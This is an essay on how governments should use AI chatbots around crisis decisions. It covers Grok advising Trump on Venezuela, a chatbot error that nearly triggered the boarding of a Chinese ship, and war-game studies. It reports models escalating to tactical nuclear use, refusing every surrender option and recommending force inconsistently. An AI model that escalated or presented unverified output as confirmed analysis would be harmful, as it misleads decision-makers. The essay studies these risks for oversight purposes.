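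Earlier parts of a conversation can influence a chatbot's answer too. If Trump asked about Venezuela after a long exchange about his legacy, that exchange may have given Grok plenty of clues about what he would like to hear. Nobody has reported the order of the questions.

The earlier invented example of the cargo ship can show how wording affects the answer. The prime minister wants to know whether the neutral flag state would tolerate a search without its consent. A hurried aide who favors the search types: "The flag state depends on our trade and its government is weak. Confirm that it would accept our navy searching the ship." The chatbot replies that the flag state would probably accept the search, because its government would complain in public and then drop the matter to protect its exports.

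A colleague opens a new conversation and asks, "Our navy may search a merchant ship without the flag state's consent. What might the flag state do, how likely is each response, and what information would change your estimate?" This time the chatbot lists a public protest, a case before an international tribunal, and closing the flag state's ports to the navy. It rates a protest most likely, but adds that an election is two months away and that it has no information about any private talks between the two governments.

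The two answers can rest on the same facts. The hurried aide told the AI that the flag state was dependent and weak, and asked for one conclusion. The colleague's wording left room for the AI to mention the port closure, which the navy needs to know about if its ships refuel there. Someone who read only the reply to the aide would have no reason to ask about ports.

A neutral question should leave out the asker's hopes but include the facts that matter. If the colleague hadn't said which country's flag the ship flies, the chatbot could have offered only generalities. It also helps to ask, in a fresh conversation, why the flag state would refuse to tolerate the search. If the chatbot argues as persuasively for refusal as for acceptance, the meeting has arguments for both outcomes but no forecast of which is more likely.

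The person who proposed the operation should not write the question that asks the AI about the operation's risks. If nobody else is free to write it, a second person can read the draft and cut any assumptions built into it, which takes about a minute.

### Who sees the full answer, and who can contradict it

Musk and at least one official were present when Trump questioned Grok. The TIME passage mentions no diplomat and no specialist on Venezuela. Grok's answer, as the official recalled it, included the qualifiers "many" and "likely". People easily drop such words when they repeat an answer from memory, and a colleague told the next morning that "the Venezuelans will celebrate" would have heard a much firmer claim. Anyone who will rely on an answer therefore needs to see the question, the whole reply and any follow-ups.

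At least one person who sees the AI's answer should be able to dispute it. A diplomat with experience in Caracas might have told Trump that crowds in the first week are a poor guide to who will govern in the third month. But anyone in that room who doubted Grok would have had to correct the president about a product in front of its owner. The House Democrats complain that Trump "consulted Grok—but not Congress" about Venezuela. Their motives are partisan, but members of Congress could at least have asked what would happen after the celebrations.

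The convener can make it easier to object by asking a named expert for an opinion before showing the AI's answer. The expert then has a position to defend, and everyone can see any disagreement. An expert who sees the answer first may make only slight changes to it.

### What the owner of the system stands to gain

Governments expect advisers to declare any financial stake in a decision, and they should expect the same when the advice comes from a company's product. Musk has a considerable stake in Grok's standing with the government. The Department of Agriculture is sponsoring xAI's application for a high-level federal security approval, and the Treasury and the health department also use Grok, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. In June 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief called Grok crucial to national security. The administration then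 cited his statement in court to support an xAI data center, in a case where the NAACP, a civil rights group, accuses the company of illegal air pollution, Lidovky.cz reported. In the week of TIME's article, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named Musk as one of three people to lead a Pentagon study on the future of war, according to Mediafax's *Trump a cerut ajutorul lui Grok înainte de operațiunea împotriva lui Maduro*.

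Much of this happened after December 2025, so it can't prove what Musk wanted at the time. He did have a reason to impress the president, since the two had quarreled publicly six months earlier. Nobody has produced evidence that Musk or xAI influenced the answer about Venezuela.

The company that owns the AI can benefit in several ways, which call for different precautions. It may gain from a particular answer, as an arms manufacturer would if its chatbot favored an airstrike. It may gain from any answer that pleases the leader, because a satisfied leader is more likely to give it contracts. It may also gain from learning the question. A president who asks about capturing a foreign leader a month before doing so gives everyone in the room a hint of his plans, though in this case the president had already made his hostility to Maduro plain. The exchange may also remain on the company's computers.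 MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* reports that the House Democrats asked whether AI vendors can keep or read White House prompts.

Companies can also change what their systems answer, deliberately or by mistake. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler. In their letter, House Democrats blamed adjustments made by Musk, according to IBTimes UK, while xAI at the time blamed a faulty software update. A review by the General Services Administration, which handles federal purchasing, found Grok too easily influenced by biased data or outside meddling, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The New Republic's *Trump Team Finally Realizes Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Is a Disaster*. The New Republic is openly hostile to Musk, but it attributes the finding to the government.

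Switching to another company's system brings in that company's interests instead. The Pentagon used Claude, made by Anthropic, in the January attack on Venezuela, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Lidovky.cz. Anthropic later fell out with the Pentagon over how the military may use Claude. Putting the same question to systems from two rival companies can expose an answer that serves one company's interests. This is less useful against flattery, because both companies want satisfied customers.

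The simplest precaution is to keep the AI company's owner and employees out of the room while anyone asks the AI about a pending decision. An engineer can explain the system beforehand and stay available for technical questions. The convener should also tell participants which AI product the staff used and whether its owner has contracts that depend on the outcome.

### The Swedish prime minister's second opinion

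Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, told the business newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he often used AI tools, including ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat, for a second opinion. He said he asked, for example, what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said that Kristersson did not enter security-sensitive information and used the tools only for a rough idea.

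Simone Fischer-Hübner, a computer scientist at Karlstad University, warned against using ChatGPT with sensitive information. In an editorial, the newspaper Aftonbladet accused him of having fallen for the "oligarchs' AI psychosis". Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, argued that systems like ChatGPT reflect the views of the people who built them, and that relying on them for simple things could lead to overconfidence. "We didn't vote for ChatGPT," she said.

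Kristersson's defense is stronger on how he words his questions than on secrecy. Asking whether to do the complete opposite is a good way to find weaknesses in a plan, and he volunteered that he uses chatbots, which let critics discuss it. But a series of harmless questions can reveal what a government is considering. Dignum's objection about votes also applies to human advisers, since nobody elects a prime minister's chief of staff. The more practical difference is that colleagues can argue with a chief of staff but may never see a second opinion on the prime minister's own screen. The interview concerned everyday government, and Kristersson did not describe using a chatbot in a crisis.

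### Four ways to use AI around a crisis meeting

When *the decider uses the AI alone*, as Kristersson described, there is no delay, and the leader can ask a basic question without embarrassment. A leader whose staff filter the news also gains another source to check them against. But the leader's hopes can influence how they word the question, and nobody else is there to notice. Staff should worry if the leader cites a figure that none of them supplied, or keeps rewording a question until the answer is more welcome. Another bad sign is aides asking the same chatbot what it would tell the boss.

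If *a trained operator uses the AI in front of everyone*, participants can challenge the wording of a question before it goes in and compare the answer with what they know. But the group may settle on whatever appears on the screen, as Chivvis and Kavanagh feared. The process is also slow. If it takes four minutes to word a question and then read and discuss the answer, ten questions take forty minutes. A convener should step in if everyone goes quiet when an answer appears, if the operator starts paraphrasing, or if only the leader proposes questions.

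*A separate staff cell* can phrase a question in several ways, try more than one system and check the results before anyone senior sees them. It can also work without knowing which option the leader prefers. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council*, a proposal by Benjamin Jensen and Jose Macias from CSIS, a Washington research organization, describes something similar. The council's staff would adapt a language model to the written conclusions of past meetings. The model would summarize earlier debates and draft questions for staff to ask the departments, and experts would still do the analysis. The model would also generate a menu of policy options, which is riskier because the cell would then influence which choices the leader sees. Written conclusions are also an incomplete source, since they may omit objections that were rejected.

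A staff cell can fail without anyone at the meeting noticing. Its chief may cut a caveat to save space, or the situation may change after the paper is finished. Participants should be suspicious if the findings arrive without the questions the cell asked the AI, if they always support the same department, or if nobody from the cell is there to explain them.

*Banning AI from the meeting* stops participants from deferring to a screen, makes them defend their own judgments, and keeps the discussion off a company's computers. But it doesn't keep out text that AI drafted earlier, and participants who believe the meeting is free of AI may be less watchful. They also lose quick answers to simple questions. If people step out and come back with polished arguments, or if papers from rival departments contain the same unusual phrases, somebody is probably using a chatbot anyway.

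| Arrangement | Who words the question | Who sees the full answer | Who can contradict it | How the owner's interest enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider alone | The decider | The decider | Nobody, unless the decider shares it | Through the leader's personal choice of product |
| Operator in the room | The operator, with suggestions from participants | Everyone present | Anyone willing to speak | In the open, if the chair names the product |
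| Staff cell | The cell | The cell, unless it attaches the exchange | Experts whom the cell consults, and participants who see the questions | Through purchasing decisions made long before |
| No AI in the meeting | Staff, beforehand | Perhaps only the drafter | Participants, if the papers identify AI text | Through the briefing papers, unseen |

For a crisis that allows several hours, the staff cell is the best starting point, if it attaches its questions to its findings and sends someone to the meeting. There, participants can write down their own estimates before an operator asks the AI follow-up questions in front of everyone. This combination takes more staff time than the alternatives, and the case for it rests on reasoning and a few incidents, so a government should rehearse it before relying on it.

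A leader who likes using a chatbot is unlikely to give it up because a convener asks. The convener can instead ask the leader to bring the question and the full answer to the meeting, where the cell can ask the question again without the leader's assumptions. If the leader wants to ask something during the meeting, the operator can read the question aloud before sending it, then also ask the opposite question. The chair should invite the person who knows the country best to speak before anyone reads out either answer.

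## Trace AI-assisted reports to their sources before acting

Careful wording and a skeptical expert help when everyone in the room knows an AI is answering the question, but they do little when the AI's answer arrived earlier, inside an ordinary intelligence report. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, such a report brought US forces close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East.

### How a chatbot's mistake became an intelligence report

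Lillis and Cohen published the story on CNN on September 18, 2026, relying on four anonymous sources. The incident began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo. According to Hindustan Times, an analyst asked a chatbot about the manifest, and the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, that the government already held. It wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

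The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. The standard format made the chatbot's answer look like the work of an analyst who had weighed the sources, and the officials who received it treated it as regular intelligence, Hindustan Times reported.

The military began planning to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account, in which two of the four sources said that armed service members were preparing to board. One of those two, and a third source, said that military planes were in the air. Officials did not look deeper into the report until just before the operation, when they learned that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the material. They called the operation off. One source described the report as "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", though the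 second phrase is that person's judgment, since nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding.

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one. It also did not report where the ship was bound, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times. No one publicly confirmed or denied the account. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP. The story is therefore credible but rests entirely on people no committee can yet question.

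*米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, a commentary in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, describes the episode as somewhat reassuring because human commanders kept the final decision and officials verified the intelligence again before acting. Human oversight did work at the last step, but a human had also sent out the report, and others had planned a boarding based on it. If a required check caught the error, it was scheduled too late, because planes had already taken off. If the error was caught only because one officer was curious, someone less curious may receive the next report and miss its errors.

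### Who has to be within reach

To catch an error like this in time, the convener needs someone who can trace the claim to its source and someone who can stop the operation. They are probably different people, and neither has to be a minister.

The tracer can be a duty officer in the analyst's own office, joining by secure line, rather than the AI specialist. A specialist can explain how a chatbot tends to go wrong, but the analyst's office knows what the analyst typed, which documents the chatbot had, and what the manifest looked like before anyone summarized it. The tracer needs the original manifest, the intercepts and the full exchange with the chatbot. Before the Iraq war, British weapons experts could not do this kind of checking because MI6 had restricted the crucial report. A convener who has to protect a source can let one cleared person see everything and tell the meeting whether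 the evidence supports the claim.

The person tracing a claim should be free to answer "I can't tell". If nobody can name the document behind the claim in the time available, the group should set it aside and ask whether the plan still makes sense without it. This will sometimes mean ignoring something true, but otherwise the group would be accepting a claim because its sources were too hard to trace.

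Finding the error doesn't help if the news takes an hour to reach the ship. In the reported case, the intelligence originated in Hawaii and the boarding party was in the Middle East. The tracer needs a direct line to an officer who can hold the boarding party without reconvening the meeting. That officer should only be able to pause the boarding for a fixed time, and the decider can end the pause. Too many pauses would let real weapons get through, but a short one often does little harm at sea. A cargo ship doing 15 knots covers 30 nautical miles in two hours, which matters only if it is about to reach port or leave the area where the navy can act.

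Tracing should begin when the planning begins, so that both finish at about the same time. The chair can assign it by saying, "Find out who first read this manifest, and call me before the planes take off." If tracing waits until the plan is ready, people who have worked on the plan for hours will have a reason to hope that the check finds nothing. Readers may also be inclined to trust the text. Defense One (2026) reported on a Wharton study in which chatbot users scrutinized the answers less and less.

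Other uses of AI can also remove the information needed to trace a report. In May, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations forces, testified to Congress that during the Iran war his troops' AI "bots" took only seconds to rewrite top secret intelligence so that it could be classified as secret, a lower level (AP, *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution*, 2026). Getting the intelligence to drone operators on the ground quickly was a good purpose, and AP reported no error. But lowering a document's classification usually means cutting details of where the information came from, so the rewritten version should carry a reference number that leads a cleared person back to the original.

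Provenance checks are useful even when no chatbot is to blame. The causes of the US missile strike on an Iranian elementary school remain in dispute, but the sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed people. Investigators found that an analyst's note had gone unnoticed, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

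### What a label should contain

Stamping "prepared with AI" on every report that AI touched would be the easiest remedy, and it would have alerted the officers who received the report on the Chinese ship. But most reports would soon carry the stamp, and readers would stop noticing it. *Senior DOW Tech Official Says Department AI Use Up 1,775%* (2026), published by the War Department (the administration's new name for the Defense Department), reports that about 1.5 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel now use AI, up from about 80,000 a year earlier.

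Labeling the particular claim that came from AI is more useful than labeling the whole document. The report on the ship could have included a line such as "A chatbot identified the cargo from the manifest and intercepts; no person has confirmed it." Anyone planning a boarding would then know which claim to check. A label on the whole document would not show whether AI had identified the cargo or only corrected a spelling mistake.

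Existing American rules might not have required even a general warning. The Biden administration's 2024 framework told agencies to warn readers about analysis based *solely* on AI output. The report on the ship also drew on a real manifest and real intercepts, and an analyst sent it out, so its author could have argued that the rule did not apply. Officials told CNN that parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards, with no single standard for verifying the output. An officer who receives a report from another command therefore cannot assume that its author checked it the way the officer's own staff would.

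### Why three matching reports may count as one

Officials who doubt a report naturally look for a second one that agrees with it. How much the second report should reassure them depends on its source. A small calculation, using only invented figures, shows how much the source matters.

Suppose that one in ten ships of a certain type carries nuclear-related cargo, so the convener starts with a 10 percent estimate. Then a report arrives that is ten times as likely to appear if the cargo is nuclear-related as if it is harmless. Among 1,000 such ships, 100 carry nuclear-related cargo and 900 do not. If reports flag 80 percent of the first group, or 80 ships, they also flag 8 percent of the second, or 72 ships. Of the 152 flagged ships, 80 carry nuclear-related cargo, which is about 53 percent. The report raises the estimate from 10 percent to about 53 percent, but the navy would still have about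 a 47 percent chance of boarding a harmless ship.

Now suppose three reports of this quality agree, and each has its own source and its own reasons for error. All three would flag about 51 of the 100 dangerous ships. On average, they would all flag fewer than one of the 900 harmless ships, because three separate mistakes rarely fall on the same ship. The estimated chance that a ship flagged by all three is dangerous therefore rises to about 99 percent.

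If three agencies have instead rewritten the same chatbot answer, the second and third reports add no evidence. Every harmless ship that the chatbot wrongly flagged also has three reports against it, so the estimate stays at 53 percent.

Agencies may also fall between these cases if each puts its own questions to the same model. Suppose that after wrongly flagging a harmless ship, the model repeats the mistake half the time when another agency asks, and that it still recognizes a dangerous cargo eight times in ten. Three matching reports would then justify an estimate of about 74 percent that the cargo is dangerous.

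The difference matters more when someone brings contrary evidence. Suppose a diplomat obtains a photograph from the port where the ship was loaded, and the photograph is five times as likely to exist if the cargo is harmless as if it is not.

| What the meeting has | Chance the cargo is nuclear-related | After the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 53% | 18% |
| Three reports copied from one chatbot answer | 53% | 18% |
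| Three reports from separate questions to one model | 74% | 36% |
| Three independent reports | 99% | 96% |

If the people in the meeting mistake three copies of one report for three independent reports, they will believe that the photograph has lowered the chance only from 99 percent to 96, and they will probably go ahead. The correct figure is 18 percent, which means that the ship is probably harmless and the photograph should have stopped them.

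Nobody knows the real error rates of chatbots reading ships' manifests, and officials in a crisis will not calculate probabilities. But they can count the separate sources behind matching reports. The chair can ask how many of those reports would still be supported if the first one turned out to be wrong.

The press coverage of the Chinese ship has the same weakness. The Straits Times, Hindustan Times and Engadget all ran the story, but they relied on CNN, so all four articles depend on CNN's four sources. Some accounts also differ from CNN's. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering the error, whereas CNN credits officials and says the analyst compiled the report. Toyo Keizai reports that armed soldiers were aboard the planes and that the error was discovered minutes before the operation.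 Neither detail is in the CNN passages that Slashdot quotes.

### How agencies come to share a model's mistakes

Intelligence services have long worried about circular reporting, in which one agency's claim returns from another and looks like confirmation. Shared AI systems can cause the same problem without anyone copying anything. Many products can use the same foundation model, a large AI system, as their base, so two agencies may open programs with different names and still be asking the same model. A former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

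Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how leaders make decisions in crises, warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (TIME, 2026) that AI may hand leaders "back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, which appears to summarize the same essay, predicts that the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the military services will probably rely on the same foundation models, built from overlapping data. The essay calls the result "synthetic consensus", in which institutions appear to have reached the same view independently although shared models produced part of it.

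This is a forecast, and there is some evidence against it. The Pentagon has several AI suppliers. SpaceXAI reportedly agreed in February to let the military use Grok, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed in May to offer it their AI technology, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. Agencies that use rival models will not make exactly the same mistakes. But companies train their models on much of the same public text, and in a crisis every agency may give its model the same manifest. If the manifest is ambiguous, changing the model may not help much.

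A second opinion is better when it comes from something other than an AI. If a ship is suspicious, for example, an officer could read the manifest in its original language, or an embassy could ask the loading port what went aboard. Agencies may agree because they are right, and a meeting can use a source of this kind to find out whether they are.

### What one number can hide

When advisers disagree, a leader short of time may want a single figure. An AI can produce one in seconds, but the leader then no longer sees what they disagreed about.

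In spring 2011, President Barack Obama's advisers debated whether Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had substantially the same intelligence, but their estimates of the probability that he was there ranged from a low of 30 or 40 percent to a high of 95 percent, according to a 2015 article by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser. US forces raided the compound on May 1, Washington time, and found him there.

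In the essay that HeadTopics summarizes, a hypothetical AI merges these views into a 63.7 percent probability. The decimal point would suggest a precision that none of the advisers had. The figure would also hide which clues each adviser believed or dismissed, and how they weighed the risk of acting against the risk of doing nothing.

Suppose five advisers all put the chance of an event at 60 percent. Their average would be the same if three said 90 percent and two said 15, but they would then have much more to discuss. The two doubters may know that a key source has lied before, or may have missed a report that the others read. Either would be worth five minutes of the president's time, but nobody looking only at the average would think to ask.

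Friedman and Zeckhauser make a serious case for the other side, arguing that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into a single, clearer estimate. They say Obama found the debate over percentages confusing and even misleading. He also had to either order the raid or not. A leader eventually has to settle on one view of the odds, and a range of opinions doesn't provide one.

The order of work can satisfy both sides. Before the group combines any estimates, each adviser writes down their own and the fact that matters most to it. The chair then asks the advisers with the highest and lowest estimates to explain their reasoning, and only afterward does the group look for a single figure. An AI could compare the written reasons and point out, for example, that four estimates depend on one intercept. The essay recommends something similar, a system that looks for the strongest competing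 explanations and separates facts from inference. Advisers should also mention whether they consulted a chatbot before writing, because if most of them asked the same one, their estimates will have moved closer together before the meeting.

### The Turing Institute's proposals, and Britain's position since

The most detailed proposals for telling leaders about AI's role in their intelligence come from Britain. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for the government, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned a study from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. For that study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and officials, and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to invented AI findings about a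 threat to an election.

The officials were more willing to trust an AI's finding when an ordinary source that they could interpret supported it, which the arithmetic justifies. They also trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. Their technical knowledge varied greatly. The exercise was small, and the officials knew that researchers were watching, so they may have been more careful than they would be in a real crisis.

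Hughes and colleagues think refusing to use AI is also risky because analysts who can't search all the available material may miss a warning. They say the intelligence body that produces an assessment should be responsible for checking the AI's accuracy. They recommend that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, an office Britain set up after the Butler review, write guidance with standard wording for AI's limitations and a threshold for when to tell leaders that AI was involved. They want assessments to stay readable for non-specialists, with technical detail available on request. They also recommend a review of what training analysts need, basic training for decision-makers and their staff, short expert briefings before high-stakes meetings, and a formal accreditation program for the AI systems.

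The briefings are most relevant to who should attend. Experts from the government's network of scientific advisers would explain the AI's limits immediately before the meeting, so that leaders could judge how much to trust it. Hughes and colleagues made the briefings optional and suggest that they may become unnecessary as leaders grow comfortable with AI. But leaders who already trust the system are the most likely to decline a briefing, and a leader can become comfortable with a system that has not improved. It would be safer to end the briefings when the system's record on similar questions justifies it.

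The proposals would only partly have covered the case of the Chinese ship, because Hughes and colleagues left out operational and tactical decisions and AI-assisted intelligence from allies. An interception starts as an operational matter and becomes a strategic one when a minister has to explain it to Beijing. A British prime minister could receive a report like the American one from Washington, and no British analyst would be able to see the exchange behind it. The convener would then need a tracer in the allied government, and should arrange that contact before a crisis.

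Before the study, Britain's Common Analytical Standards already required all intelligence analysis to be auditable, and its analysts already used a standard "probability yardstick" to express how likely something is. The chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of GCHQ welcomed the study in a foreword that does not commit the government to any of the six recommendations. A British official who arranges a crisis meeting should therefore ask the Professional Head's office which recommendations are in force, starting with the threshold for disclosure. If there is no threshold, the official can set one for the meeting by requiring that any claim that would change the decision if it were false come with the name of someone who has seen the original evidence.

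## Test how people and AI advise together before a crisis

A government can test the arrangements proposed so far in an exercise, where mistakes do little harm. Since 2023, researchers have studied parts of the problem, mostly by having AI systems play national leaders or by giving volunteers simpler tasks than a cabinet faces.

### A human committee and GPT-4 in the same crisis

In December 2023, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran the same imaginary crisis with two versions of the Deputies Committee, the group of second-ranking officials that prepares decisions for the National Security Council. People played one committee, and GPT-4, then the model behind the best version of ChatGPT, played every member of the other, given only the scenario and instructions. In the scenario, set in 2026, an American destroyer breaks down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese forces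 block the ships sent to help it. Institute staff played China and responded to each committee separately, turn by turn.

The people were more aggressive, according to Jaffer and Jones (2024), in *Artificial Instinct*. They threatened force, launched cyberattacks, imposed wider sanctions and escorted merchant ships through the strait. GPT-4 recommended high-level diplomacy and tried to keep the confrontation small. The China team backed down against the people. Against GPT-4, it attacked Kinmen and Matsu, islands that Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast, to prepare for an invasion. (In another passage, Jaffer and Jones write that China decided to invade Taiwan itself.)

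The game doesn't show that a cautious AI would lose Taiwan. The institute ran it once, with one model, and Americans played China. Jaffer and Jones acknowledge that the China team was not fully separated from the human committee's conversations. The human committee had also decided not to defend the two islands, so its firmness was partly a bluff.

The exercise is more informative about what each side overlooked. GPT-4 proposed evacuation plans, humanitarian aid, a campaign to win public support and a response to Chinese propaganda, none of which the people had considered. In debriefings, they said they would have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had suggested them. But GPT-4 also ignored some questions, and the organizers did not ask again because they wanted to keep the game realistic. GPT-4 mostly kept to its opening priorities, while the people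 shifted toward longer-term aims as the crisis developed.

A convener could therefore have staff use an AI to list neglected tasks before the meeting, and have someone check which questions the AI skipped. Jaffer and Jones never put people and GPT-4 on the same team, so they could not test the arrangement their players said they wanted. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which gave models the same briefings and options as human participants, reported that systematic comparisons of models and people in realistic simulations were still scarce two years later.

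Exercises like this one can blur three separate questions: whether the AI's advice is good, whether people rely on it appropriately, and whether a group corrects it better than one person would. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others. Even an excellent system can mislead a minister who has stopped checking it, and a minister who distrusts every machine will reject sound advice.

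### Whether the advice is good

The early war games used models that are now several generations old. In one published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models respond to one another over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five were prone to sudden escalation. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and it was the only one whose developer had not trained it further on human ratings of its answers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes another 2024 study, in which Lamparth and colleagues found that changes to the scenario shifted models' responses and that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis. The opposite happened at George Mason. The models, options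 and instructions all differed, so it makes little sense to call AI advice hawkish or dovish in general.

Tests of newer models did not settle the question. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games at King's College London. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and could announce one action while taking another. The simulation randomly replaced some choices with more violent ones to imitate accidents.

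The models often went beyond threats and used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Claude did so in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model ever chose any of the eight options on the list for conceding or surrendering. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule raised its already extreme choices to the top of the scale.

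The result most relevant to a crisis meeting is that GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons more often under a deadline. In games without one, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold only 17 percent of the time and lost all four games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed that threshold every time and won six of eight. Payne cautions that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of other scenario details. With so few games, the percentages are also rough.

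A model that plays a ruthless ruler when asked to might still give a minister cautious advice, and companies have since released successors to all three models. But real crises nearly always have deadlines, and staff who test a system only on unhurried questions could misjudge how it will answer urgent ones. The staff cell can ask the AI the same question with and without the deadline, and tell the meeting if the advice is more forceful when the deadline is included.

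Jensen and colleagues came closer to testing advice by asking eight models to recommend a course of action for a named country. Experts in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios, which covered nuclear escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers asked each model each version of each question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when the country was North Korea.

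All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and at least four agreed on 67 percent. In one example, Llama recommended threatening conventional force in four answers and using it in one. A president who asked once and got the answer recommending the use of force wouldn't know that the other four were milder. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't show which model advises best, and some variation between countries may be sensible. But the disagreement is a reason to have staff ask an important question several times before the meeting and report all the answers.

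### Why one good memo proves little

Alex de Waal, a researcher at Tufts University, describes a simpler test in the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* He asked Claude to write a 2,000-word memo from the national security adviser to the president on the possible outcomes of joining Israel in attacking Iran, using only material made public by February 26, 2026, two days before the war began.

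Claude produced the memo in about four minutes. It predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting for the military situation to become clear, and would strike American and Gulf facilities. It gave a rapid political collapse in Iran a 10 to 15 percent chance, a prolonged regional war 40 to 50 percent, and a stalemate that strengthened the hardliners 35 to 45 percent. It put the chance of a deal with factions of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, similar to what happened in Venezuela, close to zero. It also warned that American and Israeli aims would diverge. De Waal checked the dates of the sources, found none later than February 26, and left readers to draw their own conclusions.

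The memo is impressive, and Iran did close the strait. But de Waal reports a single run, and another might have put the chance of collapse much higher. He also helped Claude considerably by specifying a strike that began by killing the supreme leader, as the war did, and by asking for the risks of Iranian retaliation. Somebody advising Trump in February would have had to think of those things on their own. Checking the dates of the sources is sensible, but later events could still have reached the memo another way, such as through Claude's training data, and de Waal doesn't say which version he used.

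One forecast also can't show how often the system raises false alarms. If Claude predicts disaster for every military operation, it will be right about every disaster, but its predictions won't help leaders tell which operations will succeed. A fairer test would use the same wording for perhaps twenty past operations, including some that went well, run each prompt many times, and have someone who doesn't know the outcomes score the answers. Recent operations would work best because their outcomes are less likely to be in the model's training data.

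Even an accurate memo might have changed nothing. If Gabbard and Caine warned Trump as reported, he had already heard much of what Claude would have told him. Anyone claiming that the memo would have helped would need to show that a president who overrode his own officials would have listened to a chatbot, or that the memo would have given those officials a better argument.

### Whether people rely on it appropriately

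The opposite of automation bias is *algorithm aversion*, the rejection of a machine's advice in favor of one's own judgment. Both can lead to deaths. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

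Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

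When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. It made little difference whether the source was an AI or a person. The public hardly reacted to the description.

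Kahn and colleagues found no such advantage in accepting good advice. They counted correct advice as rejected in about 44 percent of the cadets' trials and 45 percent of the public's. Those figures probably overstate aversion. The count covers 516 cadet trials, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. Keeping a correct answer in those rounds wasn't a rejection of the advice.

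The researchers think military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' better record, but they could not prove it. The cadets volunteered for a small course credit, and the public had answered the same questions three years earlier, in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. A minister's task is also harder in one respect. The participants could check the advice against a guide to aircraft shapes, but there is no such guide to how a neighboring government will react to a blockade.

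Still, the study gives a convener a reason to choose people who have practiced with AI and seen it fail over people who are merely senior. It also supports telling everyone present how thoroughly the system has been tested, on what kind of question, and with what result. For example, a minister who hears that the system misread 6 of 40 manifests in last month's test can better decide how much to trust it than one who hears only that it is the ministry's system.

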